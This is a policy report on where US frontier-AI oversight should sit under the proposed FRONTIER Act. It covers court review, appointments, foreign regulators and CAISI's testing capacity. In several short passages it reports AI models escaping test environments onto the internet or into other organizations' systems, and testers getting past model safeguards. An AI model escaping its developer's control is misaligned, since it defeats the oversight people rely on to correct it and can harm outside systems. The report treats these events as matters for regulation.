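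| 10^26 operations, which the under secretary may increase | The under secretary, but only upwards | A reasoned increase should stand; a decrease would fail |

The weakness in the third wording could appear years later. Suppose Commerce uses a computing threshold for a decade, and then someone invents a way to train dangerous models with very little computation. If Commerce switched to a test based on capabilities, a skeptical court might find that Congress had not clearly authorized the expansion, according to the paper. Congress could prevent this by listing capabilities among the conditions Commerce may use. The drawback of a very broad grant is that it leaves unelected officials to decide whom the law covers.

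Small drafting errors can also cause trouble. The July text lets the under secretary raise the threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The drafters obviously meant the twelfth paragraph, which defines a frontier model, because "l" is the twelfth letter. A court would very likely correct the error, but the sponsors should still fix it so that a developer can't use it in a legal challenge.

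In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Kagan predicted that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. The LawAI paper considers this somewhat exaggerated, because express grants of authority survive, but it expects agencies to regulate more cautiously for fear of lawsuits. Both views seem right for different statutes, since a Congress drafting in 2026 can anticipate only some ambiguities and assign them to an agency.

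The decision also changes the argument that agencies deserve trust because they are expert. Expertise no longer entitles an agency to the last word on the limits of its own power, but it still counts when the agency finds facts or chooses among options that Congress has expressly left to it. It can also help the agency persuade a judge to accept its reading of a technical term. Weak expertise at Commerce would therefore be a legal problem as well as a practical one, because the department would lose cases that a better-informed regulator might win.

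### Appointments: may the secretary choose the regulator alone?

The Constitution requires the president to nominate the government's principal officers and the Senate to confirm them, but Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary alone would choose the under secretary, which would be lawful only if the under secretary is an inferior officer.

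In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court described inferior officers as people whose work Senate-confirmed officials direct and supervise, so an officer's rank and importance do not settle whether the officer is inferior. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges in the Commerce Department, whom the secretary appointed. They could cancel a patent, and no Senate-confirmed official could review their decision. The Court found this arrangement unconstitutional, but it kept the judges and gave the Patent Office's director the power to review their decisions.

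In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the secretary of health's appointment of a volunteer panel whose recommendations determine which preventive services insurers must cover. The vote was six to three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025) attributes the decision to the secretary's power to remove the members at will and to review their recommendations before they took effect.

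The under secretary meets the removal condition because the FRONTIER Act provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Joondeph (2025), in *The Braidwood decision and HHS*, explains that an officer appointed by a department head serves at that person's will even if the statute does not mention removal. The bill also avoids a dispute in *Braidwood* by explicitly giving the secretary the power to appoint. According to *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, another Cato article, the justices in that case asked for extra briefs on whether Congress had given the secretary that power "by law".

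The bill is weakest on the secretary's power to review the under secretary's decisions. It assigns rules and licenses to the under secretary by name and has no clause letting the secretary reverse them, but it gives the secretary final authority over emergency orders. A challenger would argue that the sponsors knew how to grant final authority and chose not to for rules. The government would answer that a secretary who can fire an official can control that official's decisions. Harvard Law Review's *Appointments Blog Essay* finds that *Braidwood* left unclear how the power to remove an official interacts with the power to reverse that official's decisions, so neither side could be sure of winning.

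The office would probably survive a constitutional challenge. A court could read a power of review into the statute, or add one as the justices did in *Arthrex*. But the case might take years, and meanwhile developers could question every rule and license. A sentence placing the under secretary under the secretary's "supervision and direction" would remove most of the risk, but it would also make it easier for a political appointee to overrule the department's head of AI security. Senate confirmation would settle the constitutional question without making such overruling easier, though it could delay the start of an office that already faces a tight deadline.

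### How far would judges trust a finding made in an emergency?

If the secretary halted a model because tests suggested it could help a novice make a pathogen, a judge reviewing the order would decide independently what the statute means, including whether a danger two years away counts as "impending". The judge would defer much more to the secretary on whether the tests support the finding. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise.

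That deference has to rest on a record. The secretary must set out the factual basis for a final order in writing, and a finding based on published test methods would be hard to overturn. A judge would probably defer less to a secretary who had published no methods, overruled the under secretary without explanation, or relied mainly on a report from the developer's competitor.

The government can lose in court even when it cites national security. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, 2026, in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a different power, so it is only modest evidence of how a court would treat an emergency order against a model.

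The FRONTIER Act allows developers to bring only constitutional claims in court before a final order. At that stage, a developer could argue that the emergency section delegates too much authority, but not that the secretary got the facts wrong. The bill also bars a developer that defies a final order from disputing the order's validity when the government sues for penalties.

A final order might also lapse before the courts finished reviewing it. Judges normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide. In *Consumers' Research*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a charge that had applied for only three months, because that was too short for full review and the challengers could expect to pay similar charges again. A developer would find it harder to show that it expected another order, unless the secretary had renewed the first one or threatened a second.

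## How do other governments assign the authority?

Governments outside the United States have mostly given AI oversight to a department that also helps the industry grow, as the bills in Congress would. They differ much more in how much power they give it. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from all 27 EU countries, while the British institute that tests many of the same models relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

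### The European Union's AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, national authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

The AI Office does this work for the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the office inside the Commission's digital department and made it follow that department's annual management plan. The AI Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, so it has no separate legal identity. Its staff investigate and help prepare decisions, which the Commission then makes.

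Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission that they are building one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. They do not need permission to release it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers it can use. The Commission can demand documents, including summaries of training data. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

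The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A laboratory with €200 million in revenue could owe up to €15 million, because 3% of its revenue is only €6 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to defy an emergency order for 150 days to owe that much.

Before ordering a fix or a withdrawal, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Commerce's settlement with Anthropic in June 2026 was similar in substance, but no statute set out a procedure for it.

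The AI Office prefers to start with even less formal talks with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says this would not change in August. The talks can probably fix a problem faster than a formal case would, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the office is persuading developers to comply or letting them off.

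The first serious test of the new powers came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organizations' systems over the summer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel on October 9. On the panel's advice, the AI Office sent both companies questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the questions and was assessing the replies.

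The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during a test but start to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading would let the Commission act only after a model had escaped. Bloomberg's sources raised another possible argument, that the escapes reveal a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A duty to assess risks before an escape would be more useful, and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would check for the same thing in the United States. No court has ruled on either reading.

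The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in late July, expands the AI Office's role by giving it exclusive supervision of AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI for law enforcement, border management and financial institutions. When national authorities ask the office to act on a product it supervises, it has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why. The FRONTIER Act could set the same deadline for the secretary of commerce to answer IVO referrals.

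### Promotion and trade pressure in Brussels

Under the decision that created it, the AI Office must also "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness. Its operating money comes from the part of an EU spending program meant to build up AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units and about 125 staff. One unit handles AI safety and another handles regulation and compliance. The others cover innovation, robotics, health and "societal good".

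On July 30, 2026, three days before the enforcement powers began, the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centers for training and running models. They will receive up to €10 billion in EU and national money. Virkkunen called the launch a milestone, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*. The AI Office coordinates the wider plan that includes the gigafactories, according to the official EU site data.europa.eu. To secure chips for the centers, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

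This conflict of interest may not work as it would in Washington. Critics of Commerce fear that it will go easy on the companies it promotes, which are also the leading developers. Most of the developers the AI Office supervises are American, while much of the promotion is meant to help European companies compete with them. An official who favored European industry might therefore be too harsh on OpenAI and too lenient with the French developer Mistral. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warns of errors in both directions. Bruegel found no evidence by March 2026 that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly, but it points out that a failure to open a case is very hard to prove.

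Critics in Brussels worry most about trade. Zenner and Koomen argue in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) that the Commission cannot enforce rules against American companies impartially while it negotiates tariffs and security with their government. They write that it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after US tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a fine on Google in early 2026. Media reports in 2025 described the trade commissioner lobbying to delay a penalty on Google (Bertuzzi, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, 2026).

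These cases involve competition and platform law, so they are indirect evidence about AI. The Commission also later ruled against Apple and Meta and fined X €120 million. Still, the delays suggest that trade affects its timing, which matters more for a dangerous model than for an app store. Formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI would be a harder test, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

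Zenner and Koomen also point out an inconsistency. The EU often requires national regulators to be independent when it delegates enforcement to them, as its data protection law does, but it places no equivalent duty on the Commission itself.

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why a more independent enforcer might help. Suppose enforcing a rule adds 5 to the EU's result and subtracts 3 from the US's, and a trade war would subtract 8 from the EU's and 4 from the US's. Each cell lists the EU's result first.

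| | US retaliates | US does not retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | −3, −7 | 5, −3 |
| EU holds back | −8, −4 | 0, 0 |

If the Commission believes that the US will retaliate whenever the Commission enforces the rule, it expects a payoff of −3 from enforcing and 0 from holding back, so it holds back. If an agency enforces the rule and the Commission cannot stop it, the US gets −7 if it retaliates and −3 if it doesn't, so retaliating leaves it worse off.

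The argument depends on the US giving up a threat that no longer works, but Bruegel's own example shows that it may not. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation over an investigation into X by Ofcom, the communications regulator, even though British ministers do not control Ofcom's investigations. If the US does retaliate, the EU ends up with −3 and can no longer choose 0.

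Despite this argument, Bruegel does not recommend a separate agency for the AI Act yet, because the rules are still changing and it thinks the Commission needs experienced enforcers nearby when it drafts new ones. Zenner and Koomen would instead turn an existing EU agency into an enforcement body that also covers general-purpose models. EU law makes this difficult. A 1958 court ruling stops the Commission from giving outside agencies wide discretion, though a 2014 ruling relaxed the limit for powers with precise conditions. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess in 2029 whether a separate agency is needed.

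### The United Kingdom: testing without legal power

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests frontier models before and after release, but no statute gives it a right to access a model or the power to delay its release. Developers cooperate voluntarily, as they do with CAISI.

The House of Lords discussed the limits of this arrangement on June 16, 2026, four days after Commerce's order against Anthropic. A member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including one that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The member asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial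 Intelligence*. The release was not necessarily reckless, because a tester can find some way around almost any safeguard and the developer may fix it before launch. But the British government had no legal power to overrule Anthropic's decision.

Ministers have avoided promising such a law, although Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, another minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

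Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, because those fields already have regulators. It works less well for a frontier model that can help with hacking, biology and fraud. Each regulator would see only the problems in its own field, and none of them could delay the model's release.

DSIT also promotes AI. It is responsible for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy and build more computing capacity. In March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, linked the institute's work to growth as well, telling Parliament that it works with security officials to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Because the institute has no power over releases, it has fewer chances to favor a company than a regulator does. The conflict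 between promoting AI and overseeing it matters more for the ministers who receive the institute's results, because they decide whether to publish a warning or propose a law.

Pressure for legislation grew in September 2026. At an event in Parliament on September 7, lawmakers and researchers called for licenses for advanced AI and a statutory basis for the institute, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*. On the same day, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director asking for an urgent meeting. The institute had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's first request. The delay may just mean that the office was busy, but a regulator created by statute would usually have to report to Parliament.

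A parliamentary committee also called for a dedicated AI bill that month, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. In a speech on November 30, he urged governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. An international agreement could cover the American companies that build most frontier models, which might be hard to do through a British law. But Britain could act alone to give its institute a right to test models sold in the country.

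### South Korea: one law for both jobs

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, both promotes and regulates AI. It gives most of the powers to the Ministry of Science and ICT, whose minister must draw up a national AI plan every three years. The act also provides for government help with data centers, training data, industrial clusters and sales abroad.

The same ministry supervises the safety duties, which apply to developers of models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations (the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act) and meet further criteria in the government's decree. These developers must identify and reduce risks over the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and inspect the company's premises. It can also order the company to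 stop or correct a violation.

This power is narrower than an emergency order because it depends on a breach of the act. If a developer complied with the act and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the ministry would have a weak basis for stopping it. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about 13 seconds. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could adjust.

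Korean civil society groups objected during the drafting that a ministry devoted to industrial growth was the wrong body to protect people from AI. The ministry's other projects lend this objection some support. In August 2025 it chose five teams, including one led by LG's AI research arm, for public help in building Korean foundation models. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had become science minister the month before, previously ran that arm of LG. There is no sign that this affected the choice, and experience of building large models is useful to a minister who has to regulate them. But if one of those models later needed a corrective order, the ministry would have to issue it against a project it had chosen and funded.

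The government defends combining the two jobs by arguing that Korean developers are still trying to catch up with American and Chinese ones, and that heavy penalties could discourage them. That is a reason to set light duties for small companies, but not to subject the largest foreign developers to the same tiny fine. The act requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a representative in Korea, so the government clearly meant it to apply to them.

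### Canada's failed bill

Canada came closest to openly debating whether an industry ministry should regulate AI. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger package on privacy and data. The act would have made the minister of innovation, science and industry responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, a category the government would define later by regulation.

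The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit at the company's expense, and required the company to act on the auditor's findings. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system, or offering it to others, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that it created "a serious risk of imminent harm". That standard is lower than the FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent catastrophic risk, since serious harm to a few people could meet it. The heaviest criminal fines would have been C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

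An AI and data commissioner would have helped the minister enforce all this. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that the commissioner would be an official of the minister's own department, with only the powers the minister chose to delegate. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono and colleagues (2022) objected that the department's job was to support the industry and called for independent oversight.

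The government replied in a companion document in March 2023 that creating the commissioner's role in law would separate enforcement from the department's other activities and let the commissioner build expertise. It also argued that in a new field, enforcement decisions affect policy so much that the people responsible for each needed to work closely together in the early years, under the minister's direction. Bruegel makes much the same case for leaving the AI Act with the Commission.

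The second argument is stronger, because officials do learn from early enforcement which rules work, and a separate regulator may be slow to pass on what it learns. The first is weak, because a title in a statute does not protect an official whom the minister appoints and can overrule. The government seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since in November 2023 it proposed amendments to strengthen the commissioner's role and add duties for general-purpose AI.

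The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Critics had attacked the lack of consultation and the number of important terms left to be defined by regulation, as well as the choice of ministry, so the bill's failure can't be attributed simply to that choice. Evan Solomon, whom the next government made Canada's first minister for AI, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. Under the original bill, a minister with those priorities would have decided which systems to stop.

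### China: a party body and several ministries

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which controls online content. It is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so it is even closer to the country's leader than a US department is to the president. It shares authority over AI with several ministries, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses telecommunications services, helps set AI standards, and carries out much of the country's industrial policy.

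China's central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, so in practice it needs approval before release. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed a filing. Officials can also inspect a provider, demand details of its training data, and suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

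Much of China's assessment tests which topics a model will discuss. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. A voluntary framework from the same standards committee covers dangers such as loss of control. China has one of the strongest approval powers in the world but has used it mainly for censorship, so its record is poor evidence of how a licensing scheme for catastrophic risk would work.

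The drafting of China's 2023 rules gives a rare view of what happens when ministries that promote an industry join its regulator in writing rules. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on its own in April. It required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Seven bodies, including the industry and science ministries and the main economic planning agency, issued the final version in July. It required providers only to take effective measures to improve the data, dropped the specific fines, and exempted research and products that are not offered to the public. It also committed the government to giving development and security equal weight.

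The changes fit the idea that promoters weaken rules, but companies and academics had also criticized the draft, and the Cyberspace Administration might have softened it anyway. Some of the changes were improvements, since no developer could guarantee the accuracy of billions of web pages.

Public criticism in China has focused more on overlap between agencies than on promotion. In 2023 a group led by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law that would create a single national AI office to issue permits for products on a list of high-risk uses. The government has kept the shared arrangement. Four agencies, again including the industry ministry, jointly issued the rule requiring labels on AI-generated content from September 2025.

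### What varies between the designs

Japan has chosen a lighter arrangement than any of these. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 set up a headquarters in the Cabinet, led by the prime minister and made up of every minister. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but the act contains no fines.

| Government | Body in charge | Strongest legal power over a model | Distance from ministers | Does it also promote AI? |
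|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commission, through the AI Office | Withdrawal from the market; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None; the commissioners take the decisions | Yes, and it funds computing centers |
| United Kingdom | DSIT, through the AI Security Institute | None | The institute is part of a minister's department | Yes, through DSIT |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Order to stop or correct a violation; fines of up to 30 million won | None; the minister holds the powers | Yes, under the same act |
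| Canada (failed bill) | Industry ministry | Order to stop using or offering a system; fines of up to 5% of revenue or C$25 million | A commissioner inside the ministry | Yes |
| China | Cyberspace Administration, with the industry ministry and others | Approval before release, in practice; suspension of a service | None; the party leadership controls it | Yes, mainly through the ministries |
| Japan | Cabinet headquarters | None; investigation and guidance | None; the prime minister leads it | Yes, as its main purpose |

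Governments differ most in how much statutory power they give the agency. The EU and South Korea both chose a body that promotes AI, yet the EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is about 75,000 times South Korea's, so the job of promoting AI does not by itself explain weak powers. The size of the domestic industry may explain some of the difference, because a government has less to lose from strict rules when most of the companies that must follow them are foreign. But Britain also deals mainly with foreign developers, and it has given its institute no statutory power.

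The FRONTIER Act would put Commerce near the strong end of this range. Most of the foreign designs have no comparable fixed timetable for emergency orders, but Commerce's degree of independence from politicians would be typical.

Supporters of Commerce can fairly say that they are following normal international practice, but this supports their case less than it seems to. Most of these governments gave the job to whichever department already handled technology, and few of the arrangements have faced a real emergency. All six also combine oversight of frontier AI with its promotion, so comparing them cannot show whether separating the two would make oversight stricter.

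## How much frontier AI expertise do the departments have?

The claim that departments lack expertise in frontier AI could refer to a shortage of any of four things an overseer needs: people who can test models, the model access and computing power to run the tests, officials who know how to write and enforce rules, and leaders who stay long enough to act on the test results. An agency can have one of these without the others. Within Commerce, for example, CAISI has skilled testers but has had no permanent director since July 2026. BIS has long experience of enforcement but leaves the assessment of AI models to CAISI.

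### How CAISI tests a model

The best public evidence of CAISI's competence is its work on Chinese models. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, covers a model that Z.ai, a Beijing company, released on June 16 with weights anyone can download.

CAISI's staff ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers they controlled and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up correctly. They then compared it with models from Anthropic (Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and OpenAI (GPT-5.5). In the ability tests, they used versions of the American models without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests, because a refusal would look like a lack of skill. The public cannot get these versions, so CAISI has good access to American models.

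| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real problems in public software projects | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a software tool in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

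GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot train a model on the answers. Z.ai had said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own software test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. An agency that relied on developers' figures would have missed this discrepancy.

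To combine tests of different difficulty into one score, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the design of school and psychological exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model succeeds at the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of success. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of completing a task, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

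By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A single score hides uneven abilities, which CAISI partly corrects for by scoring hacking separately. On that score, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. These gaps give officials a rough idea of how soon people will be able to download an ability that now exists only in a closed American model.

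CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the 10 tasks that involved building working attacks without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI warns that anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

CAISI can also work quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders,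 so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies. An assessment this fast would fit easily within the 45 days of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act.

These two reports measure what a model can do when asked. Neither tests whether a model would try to escape its developer's control, which the FRONTIER Act counts as a possible source of catastrophic risk. In August, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet, according to a letter to Commerce from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. CAISI's official task list, published by NIST, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks to focus on, but not loss of control. However, the center has issued guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing.

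CAISI's work on American models matters more for the bills in Congress, but outsiders know much less about it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found before release, and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

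### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its total to about $15 million a year.

| Body | Staff | Money per year |
|---|---|---|
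| CAISI | Less than a third of the British institute's | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with the loan |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than three times CAISI's | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| EU AI Office | About 125 | Part of a larger EU spending program on AI |
| A company that just qualifies as a "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act | Varies | About $3.3 billion on all AI development |

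The British budget is an estimate based on two comparisons. Transformer puts it at almost six times CAISI's funding, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts it at about eight times CAISI's $10 million. The EU figure overstates the number of people who oversee models, because several of the AI Office's units promote AI instead.

The last row covers everything a company spends on AI development, not just safety. If the company spent 1% of that on safety, its safety teams would have $33 million a year, more than twice CAISI's total. CAISI doesn't need to match a developer's budget, because testing a model costs far less than training one, but it has to recruit from the same small group of experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that these experts could easily earn more in the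 private sector and that CAISI would benefit from more resources.

Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in law, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. The bill provides $20 million. Obernolte offered an amendment in the House Science Committee for the higher figure but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

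The center nearly lost many of its staff in early 2025. The new administration planned to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). The plan targeted people on probation, which usually lasts for a federal employee's first year. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was new.

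The institute survived under its new name and was publishing evaluations again by September. But a threat like this can do lasting damage even if few people lose their jobs. Frazier (2025) argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that experts who might have joined the government would now worry about job security. The government was already short of such people. The Biden administration had aimed to hire more than 500 AI and technology experts by September 2025 and reported 250 AI hires by October 2024.

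### Who is in charge?

When Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, she said no other group in the US government could match its technical skill. She was not a neutral judge, but Transformer also reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he lasted only four days. According to MeriTalk, *The Washington Post* reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, gives a milder version, in which Commerce picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. If the *Post* is right, the White House rejected him because of where he gained the experience that critics say the department lacks.

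His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director three weeks after he was sworn in as head of NIST, and now does both jobs. Commerce said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November 8.

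CAISI also can no longer use its best-known expert, Paul Christiano, for much of its work. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became the institute's head of AI safety. He remains a senior technical adviser, but he has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will stay out of anything related to OpenAI and all model evaluations, which are CAISI's main work.

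Without a permanent director, testers can still run benchmarks, but they have more trouble getting senior officials to listen. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce forced it offline in June, and that the findings had little influence on the decision. The outcome depended much more on a struggle between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and others with access to the president, which hiring more testers would not have changed.

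### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's June 2 order. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* lists Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

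Some Republicans objected too. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI still published some work during the pause, including its GLM-5.2 report on July 17 and its Kimi K3 assessment on July 23. But the GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship or propaganda, although the administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study both in Chinese models. In August, Khanna asked Commerce why such results no longer appeared. By November, ABC News was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research, which is a little too broad because the center still issues guidance. For example, NIST is taking comments until February 22,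 2027 on a draft about how to measure the extra ability that people gain from AI. The reports on particular models do seem to have stopped, and outsiders need those most to judge the agency.

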